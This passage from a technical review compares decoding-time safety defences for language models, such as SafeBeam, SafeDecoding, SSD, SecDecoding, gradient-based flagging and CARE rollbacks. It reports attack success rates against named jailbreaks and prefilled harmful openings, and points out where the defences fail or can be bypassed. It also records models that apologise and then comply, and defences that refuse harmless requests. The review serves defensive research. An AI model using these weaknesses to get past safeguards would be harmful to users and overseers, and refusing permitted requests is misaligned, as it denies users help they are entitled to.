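An operator could reduce computation further by using SafeBeam only when a guard model flags the request. In the earlier example, the guard flagged 293 of 10,000 requests. With k and N both at 10, the average would be 0.9707 × 1 + 0.0293 × 100, or about 3.9 model runs per token instead of 100. The 198 users whose harmless requests the guard wrongly flagged would still get an answer, and users whose requests weren't flagged would get ordinary sampling. However, SafeBeam would not be applied to the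 five harmful requests that the guard missed. The three papers with SafeBeam results all use the method on every prompt, so the benefits of this arrangement remain hypothetical.

### Results on small models

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They tested each version at three stages. Straight after pretraining, they gave it the start of a harmful text to continue. They tested it again with harmful requests after instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the GSM8K mathematics problems and repeated the test with harmful requests. This benign fine-tuning contains nothing harmful, but it can weaken safety training. The ASRs were:

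| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, all three versions look safe, and there is almost nothing for SafeBeam to improve. The mathematics training then undoes most of the safety training in the ordinary model. SafeBeam is therefore most useful for a model fine-tuned for another purpose and not retested for safety.

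The paper's main result is a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 38.8% to 8.4%, which Maini and colleagues attribute to their "safety-pretrained models". This reduction requires both SafeBeam and the new training data. A company that used the same kind of model with ordinary decoding should expect an ASR closer to 23%.

### What the training data contributes

Besides adding tags, safety pretraining changes the training texts themselves. A Llama model rewrote web texts with scores of 1 to 3 as material for schoolchildren, such as podcast scripts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and a child. The new versions keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. The researchers turned texts with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, and then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethical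 principle involved.

The researchers added these materials one at a time and measured the ASR after benign fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | ASR |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe texts added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral-education articles added | 23.0% |

Removing all unsafe text from the training data made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe model after pretraining.

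The paper gives two figures for the last row, 23.0% in its charts and 20.0% in its text. The text also describes moral education as the largest gain, but neither figure supports this. The moral education articles lowered the ASR by 2.1 percentage points using the chart figure, or 5.1 using the text figure, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten texts.

Li and colleagues found much less benefit from rewriting in an artificial setting. They trained a 135-million-parameter model from scratch on a small, invented medical world of drugs and effects. The model was supposed to answer ordinary medical questions but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. They either deleted the sentences that directly linked a harm to the drug causing it, or rewrote them with a warning.

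| Training data | ASR with a supplied opening | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Correct answers to safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sentences deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Dangerous sentences rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% | not reported in the text |
| All mentions of harmful effects deleted | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |

The model could work out the dangerous answer from harmless facts. If it has learned that drug B leads to heart failure, it can also answer what causes heart failure. Rewriting did worse than deletion here, the opposite of the result on web text. The two results are compatible because the rewritten sentence in this small world still contained the dangerous fact, whereas a rewritten web page can leave out the details and teach a general attitude. Developers therefore cannot assume that rewriting makes dangerous knowledge safe.

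### What the tags and the search contribute

In models tested after benign fine-tuning, the rewritten data, refusals and moral education lowered the ASR by 15.8 percentage points, from 38.8% to 23.0%. Tags and SafeBeam together lowered it by another 14.7 points, to 8.3%. The two reductions were also similar straight after pretraining, at 15.3 and 17.2 points. After benign fine-tuning, the tag-based search had the larger relative effect. The data removed 41% of the harmful answers, and the search removed 64% of those that remained.

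These results do not show how much the tags help without the search. The 23.0% for safety pretraining matches the last figure in the data experiment, which involved no tags, so the step from 23.0% to 8.3% seems to have added both the tags and the search. Li and colleagues state that the tags are "substantially less effective" without SafeBeam, but give no figure.

The tags may help a model distinguish safe from unsafe text internally. Sam and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that read the final layer of each model. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random unsafe text a higher risk score than a random safe one. Tags and an early start gave the best results, but the differences were small, with all values between about 0.78 and 0.83.

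Some of SafeBeam's gain may come from beam search itself. Sam and colleagues compared SafeBeam with top-k sampling, which picks at random among the ten most probable tokens. In the earlier experiments with reset tokens, even the Llama model without resets was much safer with greedy decoding than with sampling, since the most probable answer to a harmful request is often a refusal. Testing beam search without the tag filter would show how much the filter adds, but neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues report this test.

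Dull or broken text can also lower the ASR, because the LLM judge in both papers was instructed not to count vague or very short answers as harmful. Beam search tends to produce repetitive text, especially with a small model without instruction tuning. Some of the drop from 28.8% to 11.6% straight after pretraining could therefore reflect worse writing rather than greater safety.

The tests of general ability do not settle this. Across nine standard tests, the model trained on raw data averaged 42.8% and the one trained on the full set of rewritten data, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9%, but there are no results for the tags or SafeBeam. The models were also too weak for some of the tests to detect a loss. They scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

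### Does the tag have to be there from the start?

Adding a tag during fine-tuning is less expensive than adding it during pretraining, but Maini and colleagues conclude that tags added this late are brittle. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% for a model pretrained with tags and about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and was given the tag only in instruction tuning.

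The gap probably overstates the effect of timing. The 8% matches the result for the model that also had the safer training data and SafeBeam, while the other model had ordinary pretraining. The rewritten texts, refusal dialogues and moral-education articles together account for a difference of about 16 points. A fairer comparison is between each model and a similar one without tags:

| Tags added | ASR without tags | ASR with tags | Relative reduction |
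|---|---|---|---|
| In pretraining | 23.0% | 8.3% | 64% |
| Only in instruction tuning | 38.8% | about 30% | about 23% |

Early tags still do clearly better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. The paper also does not state whether the model with late tags used SafeBeam. If it did not, part of the remaining difference comes from the search.

Li and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison with their own method, *Safety Reflection Pretraining*. They split the training text into segments of about 100 words and add a verdict from a small guard model after each one, "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category of harm for unsafe segments. The model learns to write verdicts on its own answers and to stop after "Unsafe", so the method works with ordinary decoding.

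The researchers trained one model with verdicts in both pretraining and instruction tuning, and another with verdicts only in instruction tuning. The first model recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses and the second 80.4%. The first model's precision was slightly lower, at 94.9% compared with 97.8%, but it was more robust when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

However, both models remained safe after benign fine-tuning. This differs from the 30% that Maini and colleagues found for late tags. One reason may be that Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the new training data and prompted the model to begin its answer with a verdict. A provider that controls fine-tuning may therefore be able to preserve a late signal with little effort. The advantage of early verdicts also shrank as model size increased to 4 billion parameters, the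 largest Li and colleagues tested, so the case for tagging during pretraining could be weaker for the much larger models that companies deploy.

### When should tagging begin?

Sam and colleagues varied the starting point within pretraining. Each of their 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. It saw only safe text at first, and the tags, rewritten texts and refusals came in after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. A fourth model, labelled 100%, saw only safe text throughout. The start that gave the lowest ASR depended on the decoding and the test:

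| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack (GCG) | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

On the first three tests, SafeBeam works best when the tags are present from the beginning of training. This makes sense because the search depends on how well the model has learned to predict them. With ordinary sampling, the tags have no direct role, and training on safe text first seems to help slightly.

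The GCG attack gave the opposite result. With SafeBeam, models that had tags from the start were significantly easier to attack than models whose tags started at 20% or 60%. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. It weakens the case for SafeBeam, because resistance to deliberate attacks is one of the main reasons to use a special decoding method. The attack also wasn't designed to lower the tag probability, so one designed for SafeBeam might succeed more often.

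Chance could account for some of these differences, because the results don't show how much the ASR would change if the researchers repeated the pretraining. The error ranges for ordinary sampling come from drawing answers five times from the same model, and SafeBeam's results have no error ranges because its answers never vary. The difference between 20% and 60% in particular deserves little weight. Repeating every pretraining run would be expensive, since one run took 32 high-end graphics processors six to seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours.

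The study also does not fully separate the timing of the tags from their quantity. A model that starts seeing tags 60% of the way through training has only 240 billion tokens left, compared with 600 billion for one that sees them from the start. Unless the later data contains a higher share of tags, the first model sees far fewer of them. SafeBeam may benefit more from the number of tags than from their early introduction.

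Sam and colleagues gave the models harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. With SafeBeam, models with earlier starts refused slightly more of these requests, but when they complied, their answers were more often helpful. The researchers suggest that more training with the tag leaves better candidates in the beam. With ordinary sampling, earlier starts slightly improved compliance.

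Alpaca consists mostly of everyday requests, so it is a weak test of whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues used 300 such questions and found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals, but their reported comparison does not include SafeBeam. The tag filter is most likely to interfere with these questions, because a harmless answer about poison or weapons shares much of its vocabulary with unsafe text.

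### A test by another group

Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM, the public model from the safety pretraining project, on harmful instructions and answers, then tested SafeBeam on it. This is a much harsher test than training on mathematics. SafeLM's ASR rose above 75% with ordinary decoding and was still above 60% with SafeBeam. Their own model, with verdicts after each segment, had an ASR of 7%.

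The result may not be a fair test of SafeBeam, which depends on a model that has learned the tag. Li and colleagues do not specify which version of the model they used. The project publishes *SafeLM-1.7B* and *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* under the name locuslab, and the full file names on their pages list rewriting, refusals and moral education but not tags. If Li and colleagues used one of these models, the tag probabilities would have been close to meaningless, and the search would have discarded half of the candidates more or less at random.

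The 7% for their own method also depends on a provider who controls both the fine-tuning and the decoding, and who can therefore mix in the original examples and prompt the model for a verdict. Without these two measures, the ASR rose to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and to 20.8% after benign fine-tuning. SafeBeam has a similar limit, because anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can switch back to ordinary sampling.

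## How can a system change the opening words of a response?

SafeBeam compares candidates at every step of a response, which takes a lot of computation. Changing only the first few words takes much less and can be enough, because a model that has begun a refusal usually continues it. The difficulty is making refusals more likely after harmful requests but not after harmless ones.

### Mixing in a more cautious copy

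Later researchers often compare their methods with *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues noticed that when an attack succeeds, the words that would begin a refusal are usually still among the model's most probable first tokens. "Sure" may rank first, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" are not far below it. SafeDecoding raises the probability of such words until one of them ranks first.

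The method needs a second copy of the model, called the expert. The researchers gave the original model 36 harmful requests, kept the answers that GPT-4 classified as refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on at most 72 of them, which took less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals so that the copy would keep the original's style of wording. If they had used refusals from a public dataset, the two models' likely first tokens might have barely overlapped, and combining them could have produced nonsense.

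For each of the first two tokens of a response, SafeDecoding does the following:

1. It lists the k most probable tokens from each model, using the smallest k for which the two lists share at least five tokens. Only the shared tokens are candidates.
2. It gives each candidate x the value P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x)), where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3.
3. It rescales these values into probabilities and chooses a token.

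The original model then writes the rest alone. Suppose a disguised harmful request produces these probabilities for the first token:

| First token | Original model | Expert | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.04 | −1.48 |
| Here | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| I | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| Sorry | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| As | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

For "I", the calculation is 0.06 + 3 × (0.60 − 0.06) = 1.68. Greedy decoding takes the largest value, so the response starts with "I", probably followed by "cannot". A system that samples can apply softmax to the five values, which gives "I" a probability of 55% and "Sure" 2%.

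An α of 0 would reproduce the original model's probabilities, and an α of 1 the expert's. An α of 3 triples the expert's changes to the original probabilities, which can cause a refusal even when the request is harmless. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.70 and "Sorry" 0.05, and an expert slightly more likely to refuse gives them 0.60 and 0.20. The combined values are then 0.40 and 0.50, so the response starts with "Sorry", although both models gave "Sure" the higher probability.

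### Why not just use the expert?

The expert could also write the whole answer, or judge whether the request is harmful. Xu, Jiang and colleagues tried both on Vicuna, an open chatbot with weak safety training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four published attacks and a helpfulness score out of 10:

| System | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | Helpfulness (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
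| Vicuna alone | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 6.70 |
| Expert as a classifier | 30% | 70% | 8% | 98% | not reported |
| Expert writes the answer | 8% | 8% | 18% | 0% | 3.46 |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6.63 |

When the expert writes the whole response, it refuses many harmless requests, and its helpfulness drops by almost half. Using it for only two tokens avoids most of that loss and adds 7% to the time per token.

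The comparison with the classifier is limited because the researchers had trained the expert to refuse requests, not to classify them. The Llama 2 version often answered the request instead of classifying it. SafeDecoding therefore makes better use of this expert, but a purpose-built guard model might have done much better than 30%.

SafeDecoding also depends on the model having some tendency to refuse. On Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training, the attack success rate stayed at 100% for DeepInception and fell only from 82% to 64% for PAIR.

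*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* intervenes even less, drawing only the first token from a safety-aware distribution and then decoding normally.

### Steering with a small draft model

Storing a second full-size model takes a lot of memory, even if it runs for only two tokens. SafeDecoding also doesn't defend against an attack that supplies the start of a harmful answer, because the two tokens it controls come after that start. Wang, Zhu and Cheng addressed both problems in 2025 with Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD).

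SSD builds on speculative decoding, a common way to make language models faster. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as writing a single token. The system keeps the tokens before the first failure and discards the rest. In SSD, the draft model is also the safety expert. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it to recover when an answer has begun harmfully.

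The system also needs a rule for when to follow the small model. After every seven tokens, it calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model proposed and the combined system accepted. If six of the seven matched, the ratio is 0.86, and the two models would evidently produce similar text. A low ratio, such as 0.29 for two matches, often means that the large model is complying while the small one is proposing a refusal.

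While the ratio is high, SSD chooses from tokens that both models rank highly and gives the small draft model a weight of only 0.3 in the formula above. If the large model's top-ranked tokens are missing from the shared list, SSD uses the large model's own list, so a weak draft model cannot block a good answer.

When the ratio falls below a threshold, SSD chooses from the top tokens of either model and raises the weight to 0.8 for the Llama models. Combining the lists matters because a large model that is already writing a harmful answer may rank every refusal word too low to appear among the top tokens the two models share. The models also tend to agree more as a response gets longer, so SSD adjusts its threshold during generation.

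The researchers tested this with harmful openings of 20 tokens. They also measured performance on the GSM8K mathematics problems and the time per token, where 1.00 is the undefended model's time:

| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR, SafeDecoding | ASR, SSD | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, SSD | Time per token, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% | 0.89 |
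| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.92 |

SafeDecoding has almost no effect on this attack. SSD helps a lot, but it lowers the 13B model's mathematics score by nearly a fifth, probably because TinyLlama is very weak at mathematics and still has some influence on every answer.

SSD hardly increased over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless questions, Llama 2 7B refused 20.8% of the time with SSD, 20.0% without a defence and 28.4% with SafeDecoding, according to an LLM judge. On Vicuna, SSD did slightly worse than SafeDecoding against attacks that disguise the request. Wang, Zhu and Cheng attribute this to the different conversational styles of Vicuna and TinyLlama.

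### Using only the difference between two small models

A small model's ignorance matters less if the system uses only what safety training changed in it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, run two small models beside the large one: a base model and a copy fine-tuned on 36 harmful requests and 18 harmless ones. At each step t, they add the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's:

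z_new = z_large + αₜ(z_expert − z_base)

If both small models are equally bad at a mathematics problem, their errors largely cancel out and the large model's answer hardly changes. But if the expert has become more likely to say "Sorry", that change carries over to the large model. Because the formula adds logits, it multiplies the odds of one token against another. If fine-tuning doubled the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" in the small model, the large model's odds would also double with αₜ = 1 and would rise eightfold with αₜ = 3.

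The strength αₜ depends on how much the two small models disagree and on how far the response has progressed:

αₜ = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here d is the sum of the differences between the two models' probabilities for a list of safety-related tokens, such as those that begin an apology. At the first token, αₜ is 9.9 for a large disagreement of d = 0.5 and about 0.95 for d = 0.01. The last factor weakens the intervention as the response continues, so d = 0.5 gives an αₜ of only 0.86 at the fiftieth token. The system recalculates d at every step and uses it as a graded risk label, without converting it to a yes or no.

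Averaged over seven kinds of attack, the ASRs were:

| Model | Undefended | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2 72B, without safety training | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety training removed | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, safety training removed | 90% | 71% | 12% |

The gain over SafeDecoding is largest on the big models, where a full-size expert also needs the most compute. The method also worked when a small Llama steered the Qwen models, which have a different vocabulary, by converting tokens to text and back. The paper reports success with GPT-3.5 too, but most rows in the GPT-3.5 table are identical to the results for Qwen2 7B, so a copying error seems likely.

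Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little, going from 64.0% to 64.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 64.3% to 63.6% for Llama 3 8B. But the Llama model fell from 51.9% to 43.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Neither test includes harmless requests that sound alarming, where an apologetic opening does the most damage.

Running three models is slow. SecDecoding cut the 72B Qwen model to 0.68 times its normal speed and the 70B Llama to 0.32 times. When the small expert also served as a draft model, the speeds rose to 1.51 and 1.00 times normal. These comparisons are too favorable to SecDecoding, as they are to SSD, because an operator can use speculative decoding without any safety method. The fair baseline is an undefended model with its own draft model.

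Speculative decoding by itself does not seem to make a model less safe. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found no detectable difference on four safety tests when the large model checked every draft token strictly, even with deliberately adversarial draft models. Some faster versions relax this check and accept tokens that the strict check would reject. According to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), this can turn a refusal into compliance, especially if the wrongly accepted tokens come early in the response.

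### Flagging a request and writing the refusal

These methods only adjust probabilities, so they can't guarantee a refusal. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) instead presents a system, GCD, that classifies requests as safe or unsafe and writes the first words of the refusal for the unsafe ones.

The detection method extends an earlier one, GradSafe. Both rely on gradients, the lists of numbers used in training to adjust each weight. GradSafe calculates how the weights would have to change for the model to answer a request with "Sure", without actually changing them. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients in certain parts of the model, so a new request whose gradient points the same way is probably harmful too. GradSafe compares gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

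GCD needs 20 example requests, ten safe and ten unsafe, to find those parts of the model. It then scores each new request twice, once with "Sure" as the answer and once with "Sorry", and flags the request only if both scores exceed their thresholds. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the best thresholds were near 0.25 for "Sure" and 0.40 for "Sorry". With those thresholds, a request that scored 0.31 for "Sure" and 0.35 for "Sorry" would pass because only the "Sure" score is high enough.

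When GCD flags a prompt, it inserts an opening such as "Sorry, I can't" and the model continues from there. The opening is the same whatever the temperature or sampling method. If GCD doesn't flag the prompt, the model answers normally. In three models, the check added 13 to 18 milliseconds to the wait for the first token, in line with the 15 to 20 that Chiniya and colleagues quote. Calculating gradients also takes extra memory, and the operator needs access to the weights.

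The paper says that GCD produces 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe. That is true of only one of its two tests with harmless requests. The published percentages also divide the false flags by all requests, harmful ones included. The table divides them by the harmless requests only:

| Test | Method | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 190 of 200 (95.0%) | 32 of 250 (12.8%) |
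| XSTest | GCD | 182 of 200 (91.0%) | 15 of 250 (6.0%) |
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 243 of 366 (66.4%) | 79 of 4,717 (1.7%) |
| ToxicChat | GCD | 266 of 366 (72.7%) | 129 of 4,717 (2.7%) |

On XSTest, GCD halves the false flags but misses eight more harmful requests. On ToxicChat, it raises more false flags but misses fewer harmful requests. Some of this difference comes from the methods' thresholds, so the results do not show that the second score improves detection overall.

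The paper's ASRs are the share of harmful requests that GCD did not flag. A flagged request therefore counts as stopped however the answer continues, and an unflagged one counts as a successful attack even if the model refuses it on its own.

GCD wrongly refused requests such as "How do I get hold of some scissors?" and a question about how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding such questions to the safe examples. This may not help much, because accuracy hardly depended on the number of safe examples in an earlier GradSafe experiment that they cite.

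### What "I'm sorry" does to a base model

Qi and colleagues had already made a model without safety training refuse by supplying an apology. In October 2026, Wang, Dravid and colleagues, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested Olmo-3-7B as a base model, meaning before any instruction or safety training. They supplied different openings for its answers to XSTest and drew eight answers to each request:

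| Opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| A full stop, a blank line, then "Okay" | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |

Starting a response with "I'm sorry" nearly eliminates harmful answers, but it also makes the model refuse nine in ten harmless requests, including one about how to stop a Python process. The opening is the same whatever the request is, so the system can only be selective by choosing when to insert it.

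The two "Okay" openings differ only in spacing and punctuation, yet one produces harmful answers about 200 times as often as the other. After the blank line, the model first writes out its reasoning about the request, which usually mentions the danger. This effect was specific to Olmo. In two Qwen3 base models, the same opening reduced refusals of unsafe requests, while "I'm sorry" had much the same effect as in Olmo.

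Wang, Dravid and colleagues trace such effects to the training text. "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in part of Olmo's training data. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" raised its score on mathematics problems from 2.4% to 37.2%. An ordinary word that often comes before one kind of text can therefore become something like a control token by accident. They did not repeat this experiment for refusals, but the model's internal states after "I'm sorry" moved closer to those for refusals in the training data.

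Models that reason before they answer may need the intervention earlier, because whether they refuse may already be settled when the visible answer starts. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that in some of these models, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning can fully determine whether the model refuses.

### When the refusal does not last

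Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 responses with SafeDecoding (12%), the model apologised and then helped anyway. Their main measure misses such cases because it counts an attack as stopped if the response contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, SafeDecoding cut the ASR for DeepInception from 100% to 2% on Guanaco, another open chatbot. But GPT-4's harm rating for the responses fell from 4.34 to 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, a much smaller improvement. The SecDecoding researchers also counted refusal phrases, so their near-zero ASRs may be too low as well.

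A safe-looking first word has a limited effect without mixing any probabilities. In an early experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues made three chatbots begin with "I'm" when answering 100 attack prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 85% to 19% for one chatbot, from 53% to 40% for another and from 85% to 38% for the third. "I'm" is much shorter and vaguer than the apology that Qi and colleagues supplied.

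Fine-tuning can weaken the link between a refusal's opening and the rest of it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a programming model on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model still had at least a 90% probability of starting with a refusal, but in 22 cases it went on to write harmful content. A system that checked only the first token would have classified nearly all 32 as safe. To address this, the researchers train the model on complete refusals during fine-tuning and also preserve its original first-token probabilities.

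An operator could instead end the response right after the refusal, so that nothing harmful can follow. That would be worse for users with harmless questions, who often benefit when the model continues after an apology. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave harmless XSTest questions to Llama 2 with SafeDecoding, 65.6% of the answers contained a refusal phrase, but the LLM judge classed only 28.4% as actual refusals. Many of the others presumably apologised and then answered the question. If those responses had ended at the refusal, the users would have received only the apology. To stop harmful continuations and keep useful ones, a system has to keep checking the response after it begins.

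## How can a response be redirected once it has begun?

To stop harm partway through a response, a system must be able to judge unfinished text and act on the result. It can stop and refuse, delete the latest words and generate new ones, or generate several continuations and discard the dangerous ones. Each check adds computation and another chance of flagging harmless text.

### A classifier inside the model

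Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, built the check into the writing model. They put a special token at the start of every input, and a small extra layer turns the model's internal state at that token into a probability that the text is safe. The other tokens predict text as usual, so the two tasks do not compete for the same output. Training adds their losses together:

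L = L_text + λ L_class

The weight λ is only 0.1 or 0.01, which keeps the classification task from damaging the model's writing. The fine-tuning data had 29,600 examples, half of them harmful requests.

The system computes the verdict again as the answer grows:

1. If the request itself looks unsafe, the system inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model completes the sentence.
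2. If the request looks safe, the classification token reads only the latest ten tokens of the answer.
3. If the verdict changes to unsafe, the token reads from ten tokens before the change to ten tokens after it. The system inserts the same refusal if the verdict stays unsafe for τ checks in a row, where τ is at most 3.

Making the model give a reason should also make it less likely to apologise and then help anyway. The attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama 2 7B were:

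| Test | Meta's chat model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and preference training | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain requests | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| AdvBench, supplied opening | 39.6% | 92.7% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| HEx-PHI, supplied opening | 60.9% | 92.7% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepInception | 36.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The fall from 39.6% to 0.4% is limited evidence that rechecking helps, because the first check alone may explain it. The requests in AdvBench are openly harmful and the supplied opening was only "Sure, here is", so the first check can recognise the request, and the inserted refusal then overrides the opening. DeepInception is a better test of the later checks because it disguises the request as fiction.

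Li and Kim used DeepInception to measure how soon the system noticed the harm:

| Unsafe verdicts needed in a row | ASR | Average token at detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 12.8 |
| 4 | 14% | 19.3 |
| 5 | 14% | 21.7 |

Requiring a second unsafe verdict delayed detection by more than eight tokens instead of one, so the verdict must often have switched back to safe. Li and Kim found that the probability hovered around 0.5 during this attack. Acting on the first unsafe verdict catches the most harm, but because the signal is so unsteady, it probably also interrupts many harmless answers. They warn of this but give no false-alarm rates. They also did not measure the helpfulness of the Llama version. A Mistral version kept most of its ability, with its MT-Bench score falling from 7.56 to 7.38.

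When the token read the latest 30 tokens instead of ten, the ASR rose from 6% to 14% and detection came at token 24, presumably because the harmless text diluted the harmful part.

Checking after every token requires processing one extra token for each token written. Li and Kim reduced this to less than 0.2 extra tokens by checking often at first, then less often, and finally not at all. The attack success rate stayed close to that of constant checking. But this schedule leaves the end of a long answer unchecked, so an attack that delays the harmful part could get past it.

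The refusal can also come after the user has seen part of the answer. In one example, the Mistral version began a story about stalking and broke off mid-sentence to apologise. In another, it failed to detect the harm and described how to commit mail fraud.

### Holding text back until it passes

Some researchers try to repair an answer instead of ending it. Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Root Defense Strategies*, argue that refusing after a single evaluation makes a model much less helpful, and they correct harmful output step by step as the model writes. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, make such repairs before the user sees the text. Their system keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer and displays only what came before. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole answer so far. If it finds harm, the system does the following:

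1. It deletes the 40 tokens in the buffer and returns the writing model to its earlier state.
2. It shows the model the request and the rejected answer, and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
3. It puts the self-criticism in the buffer, and the model continues from there.
4. It checks the new text and tries again if necessary, up to five times.

CARE does not require retraining the model that writes the answer. Reset tokens also let a model abandon a bad start, but CARE relies on a separate guard to detect the harm and keeps the text before the buffer.

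Hu and colleagues tested CARE with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a set of safety questions. Without a defence, 12.3% of the responses were harmful. The quality score is a weighted win rate against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the LLM judge. The last column gives the average number of tokens that users wait for, counting the first 40 and every rewrite:

| Action after deleting the buffer | Harmful responses | Quality | Wait in tokens |
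|---|---|---|---|
| Write again in the same way | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Add the guard's scores to the logits | 6.6% | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Subtract an unsafe model's logits | 4.6% | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| Insert only the apology | 6.1% | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| Write a self-criticism | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

Regenerating the text without changing the context helps little, because the text before the buffer still leads towards the same answer. The self-criticism changes that context. Its exact wording matters less, since a version that began with "...wait" had a harmful rate of 4.4%.

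The third row shows how much quality depends on when the system intervenes. When Hu and colleagues subtracted the unsafe model's logits at every token of every answer, quality fell to 0.01, and 6.6% of responses were still harmful. Subtracting them only after a flag kept quality at 49.6 and was also safer.

The wait averages 57 tokens but varies widely between users. Everyone waits for the first 40 tokens, and rewrites add an average of 17. If only the 12.3% of responses that were originally harmful triggered rewrites, each would need about 3.5 rewrites, which would add about 140 tokens to the wait.

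A larger buffer reduced harm more than extra attempts did. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped lowering the rate of harmful responses at about 4.5%. With larger buffers and one attempt, the rate fell to around 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, though quality also declined. A short rollback may leave in place the sentence that led to the harm, which would explain the difference.

These safety figures have a serious weakness because the guard that triggers the rollbacks also evaluates the final answers, so any harm it misses counts as safe. The remaining 4.5% are responses in which the guard still detects harm, mostly because CARE releases the text after every attempt has failed. Showing a standard refusal at that point would bring the measured rate close to zero without improving the guard's ability to detect harm.

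Hu and colleagues' examples suggest that users can notice the process, although the paper describes it as invisible to them. A user who asks how to make a walkway slippery sees an apology, in the middle of a list, for a "previous response" that CARE has already deleted. When another user asks how to find out where a girl lives, the answer contains three such apologies.

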